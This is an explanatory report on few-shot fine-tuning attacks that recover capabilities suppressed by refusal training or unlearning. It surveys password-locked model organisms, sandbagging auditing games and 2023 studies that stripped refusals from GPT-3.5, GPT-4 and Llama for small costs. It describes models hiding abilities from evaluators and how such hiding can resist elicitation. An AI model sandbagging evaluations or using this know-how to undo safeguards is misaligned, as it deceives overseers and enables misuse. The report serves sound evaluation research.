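# Few-shot fine-tuning attacks as a way to elicit suppressed capabilities in language models

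## What a few-shot fine-tuning attack is and what it measures

A few-shot fine-tuning attack briefly trains a language model on a few examples to try to restore behaviour that earlier training suppressed. The earlier training may have taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, or tried to erase dangerous knowledge altogether. After the extra training, the attacker tests whether the old behaviour has returned. The word "attack" comes from computer security and doesn't imply malice. Academic researchers and government institutes run these attacks to learn how much a safeguard can withstand.

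"Few-shot" refers to the number of training examples. Few-shot prompting is different because it puts worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, describe the attack as fine-tuning on "a limited number of samples" and set no maximum. In practice, the number ranges from one to several hundred.

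### Training a model, and suppressing part of what it can do

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one) given the text so far. The computation depends on billions of numbers called weights. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through a very large amount of general text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The model acquires most of its abilities, and most of the facts it can state, during this stage.

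Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of examples, typically requests x paired with the answers y that the developer wants. It starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them to make each token of the desired answer more probable, given the request and the part of the answer before it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) expresses this as maximising the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) over every token of every answer. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model again.

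Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. It teaches the model to decline such requests but doesn't necessarily remove its ability to answer them. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) call refusal training the primary safeguard against misuse and note that adversarial prompts can get past it.

Unlearning is meant to go further and remove particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. The developer chooses a forget set, the data whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. Li and colleagues proposed a method that minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The forget loss pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards those of a model with only a novice's knowledge of the subject. The retain loss penalises changes to its activations on ordinary text.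 If this worked as intended, a prompt that got past the model's refusals could not elicit the hazardous knowledge, because it would no longer be there. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, lists both kinds of training as safeguards but describes outright removal of a dangerous capability as so far "elusive technically".

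The word "unlearning" also covers aims that differ widely in strictness. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Exact unlearning should produce a model that matches one never trained on the forget set. Approximate unlearning limits the statistical influence of that data. Heuristic unlearning aims only for a model that will not produce the content. Most work on hazardous knowledge is of the heuristic kind, which is hard to distinguish from refusal training. This report therefore uses the term "suppressed capability" for an ability that a model once showed and that later training made it stop showing, whether or not the ability is gone.

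### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Describing what might remain after suppression requires distinguishing what a model does from what it can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) draws this distinction in terms it describes as informal, because it lacks a rigorous account. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French to English, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from someone if a suitable prompt exists but that person does not know it, so the same capability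 can be hidden from an auditor and available to whoever trained the model.

Prompting can show that a model has a capability but can hardly ever show that it lacks one, because the next prompt might succeed. Evaluators cannot try every prompt. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The best performance an evaluator gets by prompting is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Performance can fall short of the model's true ability even without any attempt to hide that ability. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

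Fine-tuning avoids the search for the right prompt by changing the model until ordinary prompts suffice. As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, the definition just given does not count a capability as possessed just because someone with the weights, or with access to a fine-tuning service, could easily bring it out by training. A suppressed capability might not appear under any reasonable prompt and still return after a few minutes of training. A failed attack does not prove that the capability is absent either, because the examples may have been poor or the training may not have generalized from them to the rest of the task. A fine-tuning attack therefore gives another lower bound on capability, often a higher one than prompting gives.

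### What the attacker trains, and for how long

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which for a large model takes a great deal of memory. Many attackers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, already described exponential growth in the literature on it. The method freezes the weights and trains two small matrices for each weight matrix that it is to alter. Where the original model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted one multiplies it by

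W + (α/r)BA

W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and the constant α scales the change. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model begins unchanged. After training, the attacker can add the scaled product BA to W, which produces an ordinary model of the original size and speed.

A and B together contain r(d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the roughly 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would adjust. LoRA also needs less memory, because the usual training algorithms store a running average of the gradient and another of its square for each number they adjust. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this memory overhead as a main reason for using LoRA. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu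 and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

The length of the run depends on three settings. The attacker divides the examples into batches, and the algorithm updates the weights once per batch; one such update is a step. An epoch is one pass through all the examples. When the batches divide evenly,

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

One of the LoRA attacks by Che and colleagues trained on 64 examples for 2 epochs in batches of 8, which takes 64 × 2 / 8 = 16 steps. Another of their attacks put all 64 examples into a single batch and passed through it once, which takes one step. A claim that a safeguard failed "in one step" or "after 64 examples" is therefore hard to interpret without both figures. The learning rate also affects the size of each step, and it was twice as high in the 16-step attack as in the single-step one.

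The attack budget is the total number of examples, steps, tokens, trainable parameters and attempts the attacker uses, along with the money spent. Tokens count because examples vary in length. Che and colleagues capped theirs at 512 tokens, so 64 of them come to at most 32,768 tokens of text. Attempts count because an attacker who tries ten settings and reports the best has used ten runs. The budget an attack needs also depends on the format of its data. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to take fewer examples when the attacker's data have the same format as the data used for unlearning. A model's tamper resistance is how much modification of its weights or activations it withstands before the suppressed behaviour returns, and any figure for it applies only to a particular attack budget.

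### WMDP-Bio and the recovered share

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from one test, WMDP-Bio, which is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that Li and colleagues published. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, according to *RippleBench* (2025). Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The model's choice is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it makes most probable, so the evaluator does not have to judge any written answer.

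The questions deal with dual-use biology and stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. Academics and technical consultants wrote them about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and had experts remove sensitive material. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, though a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. Their own method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. A fine-tuning attack tests whether a low score means the knowledge is missing.

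Developers of unlearning methods train on a forget set of biology papers, assuming that the knowledge behind the test questions came from those papers. *SHRED* (2026) reports a check of this assumption. For 92.9% of the biology questions, some keyword from the correct answer appears in the forget set, but many of these matches are coincidences of vocabulary, and a substantial fraction of the benchmark's questions depend on knowledge from elsewhere. A method that removed exactly the influence of the forget set could therefore leave the score well above chance (25%), so a score close to chance suggests that the method disrupted something broader.

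To compare attacks on different models, it helps to express the result as a fraction of what suppression took away. The recovered share is

(attacked − suppressed) / (original − suppressed)

where the three terms are accuracies after the attack, before the attack but after suppression, and before suppression. Take an invented model that scores 70% originally, 30% after unlearning and 60% after the attack. Unlearning cost it 40 points and the attack regained 30, so the recovered share is 75%.

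The recovered share can be misleading. If suppression removed only a few points, the denominator is small and noise can change the share a lot. The original score may also be the wrong ceiling, since the same fine-tuning might have improved the original model too. And the unlearning may have damaged much more than its target. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a case in which an unlearning method had broken Zephyr-7B generally. A relearning attack raised accuracy on the target knowledge by 16.5 points, but general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5% in the same run. The paper concludes that the training partly repaired a collapsed model, which seems right. A recovered share is therefore hard to interpret without a score on unrelated material.

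### Two reasons to run the attack

Some evaluators run the attack because they expect other people to run it. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, whether the developer released them or a thief stole them, and customers of some closed models can fine-tune them through a paid service. Che and colleagues give these cases as one of their two motives. The risk depends mainly on how much training it takes to restore the capability, and depends little on whether that training recovers old knowledge or adds new knowledge. Evaluators can usefully compare this amount with the training needed to teach the same capability to a model that never had it. If the two are about equal, the suppression worked as well as it could.

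An evaluator may also fine-tune a model that outsiders will never be able to train, to find out what it can do. Companies decide on safeguards partly by testing for dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues describe the resulting "inability" argument, which holds that a system cannot cause the harm because evaluations show it lacks the capability. This argument is only as strong as the effort made to elicit the capability. Che and colleagues justify going beyond prompts with the engineering principle that safety-critical structures should be tested under stresses at least as great as those they will meet in use. They treat tampering with the weights as the greater stress, which may help an evaluator learn what prompts nobody has thought of yet could elicit.

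*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) applied the attack to sandbagging, the concealment of capabilities during an evaluation. One team built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a property so that detection methods can be tested on them. These stood in for real sandbagging models and were password-locked, meaning they were trained to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting did not reliably bring out the concealed ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task did so in every sandbagging model. However, some models that had concealed nothing also improved, so a higher score was poor evidence that a model had been sandbagging.

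### Eliciting and teaching

Those false alarms and much of the dispute over unlearning have the same cause, which is that training can teach a model an ability it lacked as well as elicit one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behaviours more likely from enlarging the set of behaviours the model can reach, and points out that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can do the latter. Greenblatt and colleagues had raised this doubt about the early attacks on refusal-trained models, where it was not always clear whether the attacker had elicited a capability or reintroduced it. The score cannot distinguish the two, because accuracy rises with more data in both cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the same point about loss curves and the number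 of examples needed.

Recovering a capability with few examples is still some evidence that it was latent. A latent capability may need very little data to emerge, whereas new facts have to be in the training data, and 64 passages of biology are unlikely to contain the answers to several hundred questions on other topics. The examples impose this limit, since LoRA has enough capacity to store the answers. The complete answer key to WMDP-Bio is 1,273 choices among four options, or 2,546 bits, and a single pair of rank-16 matrices of the size worked out above has 131,072 adjustable numbers.

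Even a prompt may be able to hold many of a test's answers. Feng and colleagues calculated that an optimised string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than it takes to encode correct answers to 55% of the test. They then optimised such a string on a copy of a small Llama model that they had deliberately overfitted to the test questions. When they placed the string before the same questions, the ordinary model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

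The attacker's choice of data affects how confidently one can rule out that fine-tuning taught the model the capability rather than recovered it. Text from the forget set may restate what the model is supposed to have lost. Feng and colleagues regard recovery after fine-tuning on the retain set as stronger evidence, because that text should not contain the lost material. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data without the suppressed content, such as general encyclopaedia articles, so it is even less likely to teach the model that content.

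But accuracy can rise even when the model never knew the relevant facts and the training data don't contain them. Feng and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors, ten questions for each. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before the authors were invented, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. The model then did significantly better on held-out questions, although the training questions should not have supplied the facts needed to answer them. Feng and colleagues attributed the gain to spurious correlations in the data set, which help a model pick the right option without knowing anything about the author. If the same rise had followed unlearning, the recovered share would have included it as regained knowledge.

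## Experiments on capabilities hidden on purpose

A password-locked model does a task badly unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers know the password, so they can measure how well the model performs with it and use that score as a ceiling when judging an attack that doesn't use the password. This lets them be much surer whether the attack elicited an ability or taught it.

### Roger's predictions

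In *Password-locked models* (2023), a forum post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Fabien Roger proposed such models as a way to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying" and to learn how well a company could hide its models' capabilities from an auditor.

Roger predicted that prompting without the password would make a locked model look much weaker than it was, that supervised fine-tuning on good answers would remove the lock very quickly, and that reinforcement learning would sometimes fail. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more probable. If a locked model never writes a good answer, training can reach good answers only if a series of small improvements leads to them from the bad ones.

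The post tested only the last prediction, on four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion weights. One task was to add one-digit numbers while writing out the intermediate sums. Roger trained the models to solve problems with two to six numbers with or without the password, but problems with seven to ten numbers only after the password. Without it, their worked answers left out every number from the seventh on. Reinforcement learning barely raised accuracy without the password in any of the four models, although Roger thought that more training and expertise might have solved this particular task. The other task was to write product reviews with the highest possible star rating. The models soon found top-scoring text, often generic phrases such as "excellent product". A model with no lock, trained only on reviews of three stars or fewer, found it too, so the task was probably too easy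 to reveal much about locks.

### Building the locks

Greenblatt and colleagues, Roger among them, tested the predictions about training on larger models and harder tasks in 2024. Each of their locks required a strong model and a weak one. The strong model was a capable pretrained model, usually after further fine-tuning on the task. The weak model was smaller and had learned to imitate the strong one, so that its answers were genuine but mostly poor attempts. For every problem x in the locking set, the training data contained two examples:

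(x, the weak model's answer to x)

(password + x + password, the strong model's answer to x)

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers inserted a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples so that the model could not treat any unusual sentence as the password. They trained for eight epochs and sampled new answers from both models for each epoch.

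| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak model | Demonstrations for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct options |

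The experiments used separate problems to lock the model, attack it and score it. The attacker fine-tuned all the weights on demonstrations without the password, then measured the share of new problems the model solved.

The attacks used few examples but sometimes many steps. When there were fewer than 256 demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues set the number of epochs so that the model saw 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats. An attack with one demonstration took 256 to 1,024 steps on that single text, while Che and colleagues' run on 64 examples took 16 steps. Greenblatt and colleagues reported the result from whichever of the three lengths gave the best average score on the test problems. An auditor could do the same with any scored evaluation, but choosing the best of several runs inflates the result a little. The runs on the three tasks with written answers took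 about an hour each on one H100 processor.

### What a few demonstrations recovered

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice example is less informative than a long answer and easier to memorise. The correct option among four carries at most two bits of information, whereas every token of a worked solution shows the model what a competent answer looks like.

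In the code critique task, accuracy stayed well below the ceiling however many reference critiques the attacker used. The limit probably came from the reference critiques rather than the lock. The strong model had learned to write critiques partly through reinforcement learning, which had made it better than supervised training on the reference critiques could. When the attacker used the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations instead, the locked model came very close to the ceiling.

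Training on poor demonstrations also often failed to recover the models' full capabilities. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B itself but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw about Claude 3, because Anthropic had tried to elicit its dangerous capabilities with demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

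They also ran a control in which the demonstrations came from the weak model that the lock imitated. These should have taught nothing useful, yet accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the recovery therefore comes from training itself disturbing the lock, whatever the demonstrations contain. This effect was small compared with the gains from good demonstrations and was strongest in runs four times as long.

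Unlocking also spread beyond the problems in the demonstrations. A model trained on 512 demonstrations from a single branch or difficulty level of mathematics usually did as well on the others as one trained on demonstrations from all of them. On MMLU, unlocking spread less evenly across subjects. A model locked on both code and mathematics improved on both after training on demonstrations of one. Unlocking spread even when each subject had its own password, although locks with several passwords worked less well, since the models did better without the right password and worse with it.

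For one model, Greenblatt and colleagues used language and notation, rather than a phrase, as the password. They trained the model to be good at mathematics in English and bad at it in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. Fine-tuning on a few correct Spanish solutions restored its performance in Spanish, even though the data used to lock the model contained none.

Fine-tuning had created the locks in all these experiments, and it may make only superficial changes that more fine-tuning easily undoes. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers trained 18-million-parameter transformers from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions. Some learned the task first and received the lock afterwards, while others learned the locked behaviour from the start. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same level. That was still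 a small amount, so locking a model from the start of training did not prevent the attack, at least in this toy task.

### Scores in place of demonstrations

Evaluators may have no good demonstrations, especially if a model's hidden ability exceeds their own, but they may still be able to recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case by giving correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0.

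The researchers' simplest method was expert iteration. In each round, the locked model answered 640 problems, and they fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. Fifty rounds required 32,000 answers. They also used iterated direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two of its own answers. Twelve rounds, each with two answers to 1,100 problems, required 26,400 answers. These attacks needed no demonstrations, but each run took about three hours on one processor and required an automatic way to mark tens of thousands of answers.

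Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B. They did worse on mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so bad at it that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model imitated a fixed random distribution over tokens, as Roger's reasoning would predict. Fine-tuning first on a few mediocre answers from the larger Pythia-7B often led to high accuracy in fewer steps.

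These successes may overstate how well fine-tuning works in natural cases. The weak model had learned to imitate the strong one, so even its poor answers contained traces of the right approach. Greenblatt and colleagues list this among their limitations and note that a real model with a hidden ability might never explore enough to reveal it.

### A blind test with innocent models

All of the models in the experiments above had hidden capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, also included models that had none, and the evaluators did not know which were which. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks unless a string of otherwise unused tokens came first. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password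 was a two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the description of its tools.

A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training them and classified only one of the five correctly. In the next phase it had 80 more hours and could train on up to 16 demonstrations per task. It used only one, because more might have improved the innocent models too. The demonstration was a transcript of a stronger model, Claude, solving a problem. The team trained on it for many epochs and kept the epoch with the best score. One model, Cedar, improved so much on so many tasks that the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

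The team had no time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one demonstration would have raised its score there by about 35 points, while the password restored only 13. Something other than removing the lock must have produced the rest, so the size of a gain can greatly overstate how much a model was hiding. Models that weren't hiding anything also improved. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the plain Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 on part of a reasoning benchmark. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. After the training phase, the team classified two of the five correctly.

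GPQA and MMLU are both multiple-choice tests, but a single demonstration worked on GPQA, while MMLU had needed several hundred. The models in the auditing game reasoned before choosing an option, and the GPQA demonstration included that reasoning, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had trained on the option alone. The length of the demonstrated answer explains both results better than the multiple-choice format does.

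The game also suggests that unlocking a model's ability on one task may not unlock it on others. Training on a different task helped against Cedar's broad concealment but not against selective concealment like Oak's. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered no hidden abilities from either. An auditor who fine-tunes on an easy substitute for a dangerous task may therefore miss a model that hides only the dangerous ability.

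### Locks that alter the internal activations

A password lock is trained on outputs, so it may leave much of the model's internal computation unchanged. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) added a model organism whose hidden capability was meant to be harder to elicit. These models are first password-locked and then trained with circuit breaking, which makes their internal activations, and not only their answers, differ when the password is absent.

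*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues could elicit hidden capabilities with either prompting or fine-tuning, but not with steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation, so they recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, which they had locked on grade-school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the difference between the scores with and without the password. The attack they mainly studied, which sets an activation to the value it has when the model answers honestly, did about as well. When they applied circuit breaking to a locked model with 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the difference.

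The fine-tuning attack failed even though the circuit-broken model still had the capability. With the password, the model came within 4 points of the original's accuracy, and removing the added circuit-breaking weights restored the ordinary lock. Le and colleagues do not state how many examples or steps their fine-tuning used, so an attack with more of either might have succeeded.

The scoring method also made a large difference to their results. On a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, their activation attack seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the attack recovered 35% of the gap with coherent text.

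### A result that points the other way

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, obtained much worse results from fine-tuning. They studied attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between tokens. Comparing a model's honest and sandbagging runs, they looked for heads whose activity had become less correlated with that of related heads, and then switched those heads off or trained small corrections to them. For comparison they tried standard attacks on the released Mistral-7B models from *The Elicitation Game*, one pair based on the pretrained model and the other on the version that follows instructions. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

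| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot prompting | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Starting the model's reply for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained corrections to chosen heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

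On the ordinary password locks, LoRA did much worse than putting five solved questions in the prompt. The LoRA figures are averages of five runs that varied a great deal, with a spread of 12 points for the base model and 11 for the instruct model. But the gaps between LoRA and five-shot prompting are about 3.5 and 6 times the standard error of those averages, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The models still had the capability, since the activation attack by Le and colleagues recovered 94% of the gap in the base model and 99% in the instruct model on the same released locks.

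The task format could explain some of the failure, since Greenblatt and colleagues also needed many examples when the answer was a single option. But Le and colleagues used fine-tuning to recover nearly all of the hidden capability on multiple-choice questions, so the format alone does not prevent recovery.

The format would matter more with few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments, on models prompted to underperform. They do not report the number for the Mistral locks, nor the LoRA rank, learning rate or number of steps. If they used four again, the MMLU experiments of 2024 suggest the result would be poor. Their own tests with more data also suggest that four can be unreliable. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on four demonstrations gave an average MMLU score of 64%, with a spread of 19 points between runs, while sixteen demonstrations gave 74%, with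 a spread of 2 points.

However, LoRA did better on the circuit-broken Mistral models than on the ordinary locks, reaching 55% and 34%. The format was the same for both, and apparently so was the budget, so neither probably explains the difference. Circuit breaking is meant to have the opposite effect, and Le and colleagues found the circuit-broken model far harder to fine-tune. Their 19% is a share of the hidden performance, though, while the Mistral figures are accuracies. Niyigaba and colleagues don't report these models' scores with the password or before the attack, so the recovered share can't be calculated for a direct comparison.

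The Mistral locks also differed from those of 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU lock on prompts that contained a correctly solved question, so that solved examples would not undo it. Five such examples undid the Mistral locks, which explains the high prompting scores. The Mistral models were also trained to give wrong answers, rather than to imitate a weak model as in 2024. After LoRA, the instruct model scored 21.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Either it was still avoiding the correct option or some of its answers were in a form that was not counted.

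The source of the demonstrations may also matter. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from MMLU, while Le and colleagues say the released locks used data from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. But in the 2024 experiments, unlocking spread between subjects even when the attacker had few examples, which makes this mismatch a weaker explanation.

The locks' weakness against solved examples explains the success of prompting well. Fine-tuning most plausibly failed because it used only a handful of one-letter demonstrations, but this is unproven because the settings are missing, and it does not explain the better results on the circuit-broken models. Running LoRA on the same Mistral models with several hundred MMLU questions would test this explanation. Until someone does, the claim that a few examples are enough is well supported for long answers but doubtful for single-letter ones.

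### From planted locks to natural ones

Planting a capability behind a password lets researchers measure the errors of a fine-tuning attack. An attack that recovers 19% of what the password recovers has missed most of the capability. If a model with nothing hidden gains 10 points from fine-tuning, a gain of that size is weak evidence of hiding. An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour by fine-tuning an ordinary released model can make neither comparison and has no password to check the finding against.

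Roger thought that if a method fails to unlock a password-locked model, a capable model trying to deceive its evaluators could probably defeat the method too. He considered success weaker evidence that the method would work on a deceptive model, because such a model might hide its abilities in more complicated ways. For instance, it might keep hiding one ability after training had brought out another.

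Greenblatt and colleagues had usually trained the strong behaviour into their models shortly before the attack, so it may have been unusually easy to bring back. They consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about abilities that a model fails to show by accident. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or from reasoning about its situation.

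Some recent model organisms are designed to be harder to attack. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, without using a fixed password. Their activation attack still worked when the model gave only an answer letter, but it failed in three of four runs when they trained a model to underperform in freely written text.

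*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models that learn to withhold software vulnerabilities they have found. Their training includes reinforcement learning directly against the elicitation methods. An ordinary password-locked model serves as a reference because the password restores its performance almost perfectly. The paper also includes a model organism that it describes as maximally robust to training-based attacks, in which a separate classifier distinguishes easy from hard problems and a detector looks for the password. The design resembles one suggested in the comments under Roger's post, in which a password checker chooses between a good model and a bad one. One commenter replied that anyone with the weights and the code would see such a checker but could not tell that a model was password-locked.

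## Attacks on chat models trained to refuse

Ordinary chat models have no password that unlocks their full performance for comparison, so researchers who attack their refusal training count how often a model complies with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Compliance rises steeply after very little training, but it is harder to tell what the increase shows about the model's knowledge.

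### The experiments of 2023

Five groups published attacks of this kind in late 2023, and three of them used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used the service to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo, and also attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. In *Language Model Unalignment*, Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo and six open models. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) attacked GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

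The other two groups worked only on open models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, attacked eight models from five organisations, none with more than 13 billion weights. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, attacked models with up to 70 billion. They used LoRA and stored the frozen weights at reduced precision, which let them train the largest model on one GPU.

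| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | What the study counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Replies with the top harmfulness rating | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | 5 steps | Replies with the top harmfulness rating | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open models | 100 | Under one GPU hour | Harmful questions answered | 0–25.5% | 98.0–99.5% |
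| Bhardwaj and Poria | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | Under $2 | Harmful replies | 2.7% | 87.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Not published | Under $200 | Refusals | 95% | 0.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 | Fully or partly harmful replies | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the models or the attacks. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only replies rated 5 counted toward the percentage. Zhan and colleagues had a person label the replies to 59 requests, and they also counted answers that came with advice against acting on them. Lermen and colleagues searched the replies to 783 questions for stock refusal phrases, and a human annotator read the attacked model's replies to find refusals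 the search had missed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bhardwaj and Poria give a starting rate below 1% in their text, but their counts, 19 harmful replies to 700 questions, come to 2.7%.

The costs also cover different things. Qi and colleagues counted only OpenAI's fee, while Lermen and colleagues included the cost of producing their data. The GPT-4 figure is an estimate because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. It includes $180 for preparing the examples and about $63 for training.

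More examples helped only up to a point. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, Qi and colleagues reached a harmfulness rate of 50.0% with ten examples, 80.3% with fifty and 80.0% with a hundred. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 93.0% of harmful questions after training on 50 examples, 99.5% after 100 and all of them after 500. The training runs were also short. Yang and colleagues fitted all 100 examples into one batch, so each epoch took one step, and they trained the smaller models for 25 steps and the larger ones for 15.

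The effect extended well beyond the training examples. Yang and colleagues trained their models only on English data and tested them on 200 questions from three categories left out of training. When they translated the questions into Chinese and French, the attacked Llama model answered 98.5% and 92.5% of them, compared with about 19% before the attack. The effect was less complete for difficult requests. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 requests that were more complex than the training examples. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered ten outright and the other six only after further conversation, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing those six.

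Yang and colleagues estimated that Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make Llama-2-13B-Chat safe. Fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to undo this. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. That seems right, but the ratio of a thousand to one probably overstates how shallow the changes are. Refusal training has to teach a model which requests to decline and which to answer, and many requests are borderline. The attacker wants the model to answer everything, which is a much simpler rule to learn. It would be fairer to compare the number of examples used in the attack with the number needed to make a model refuse everything.

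### Harmless data

Fine-tuning also weakens refusals when nobody is trying to remove them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, using the whole data sets rather than a handful of examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. Training the Llama model on instructions about images raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%.

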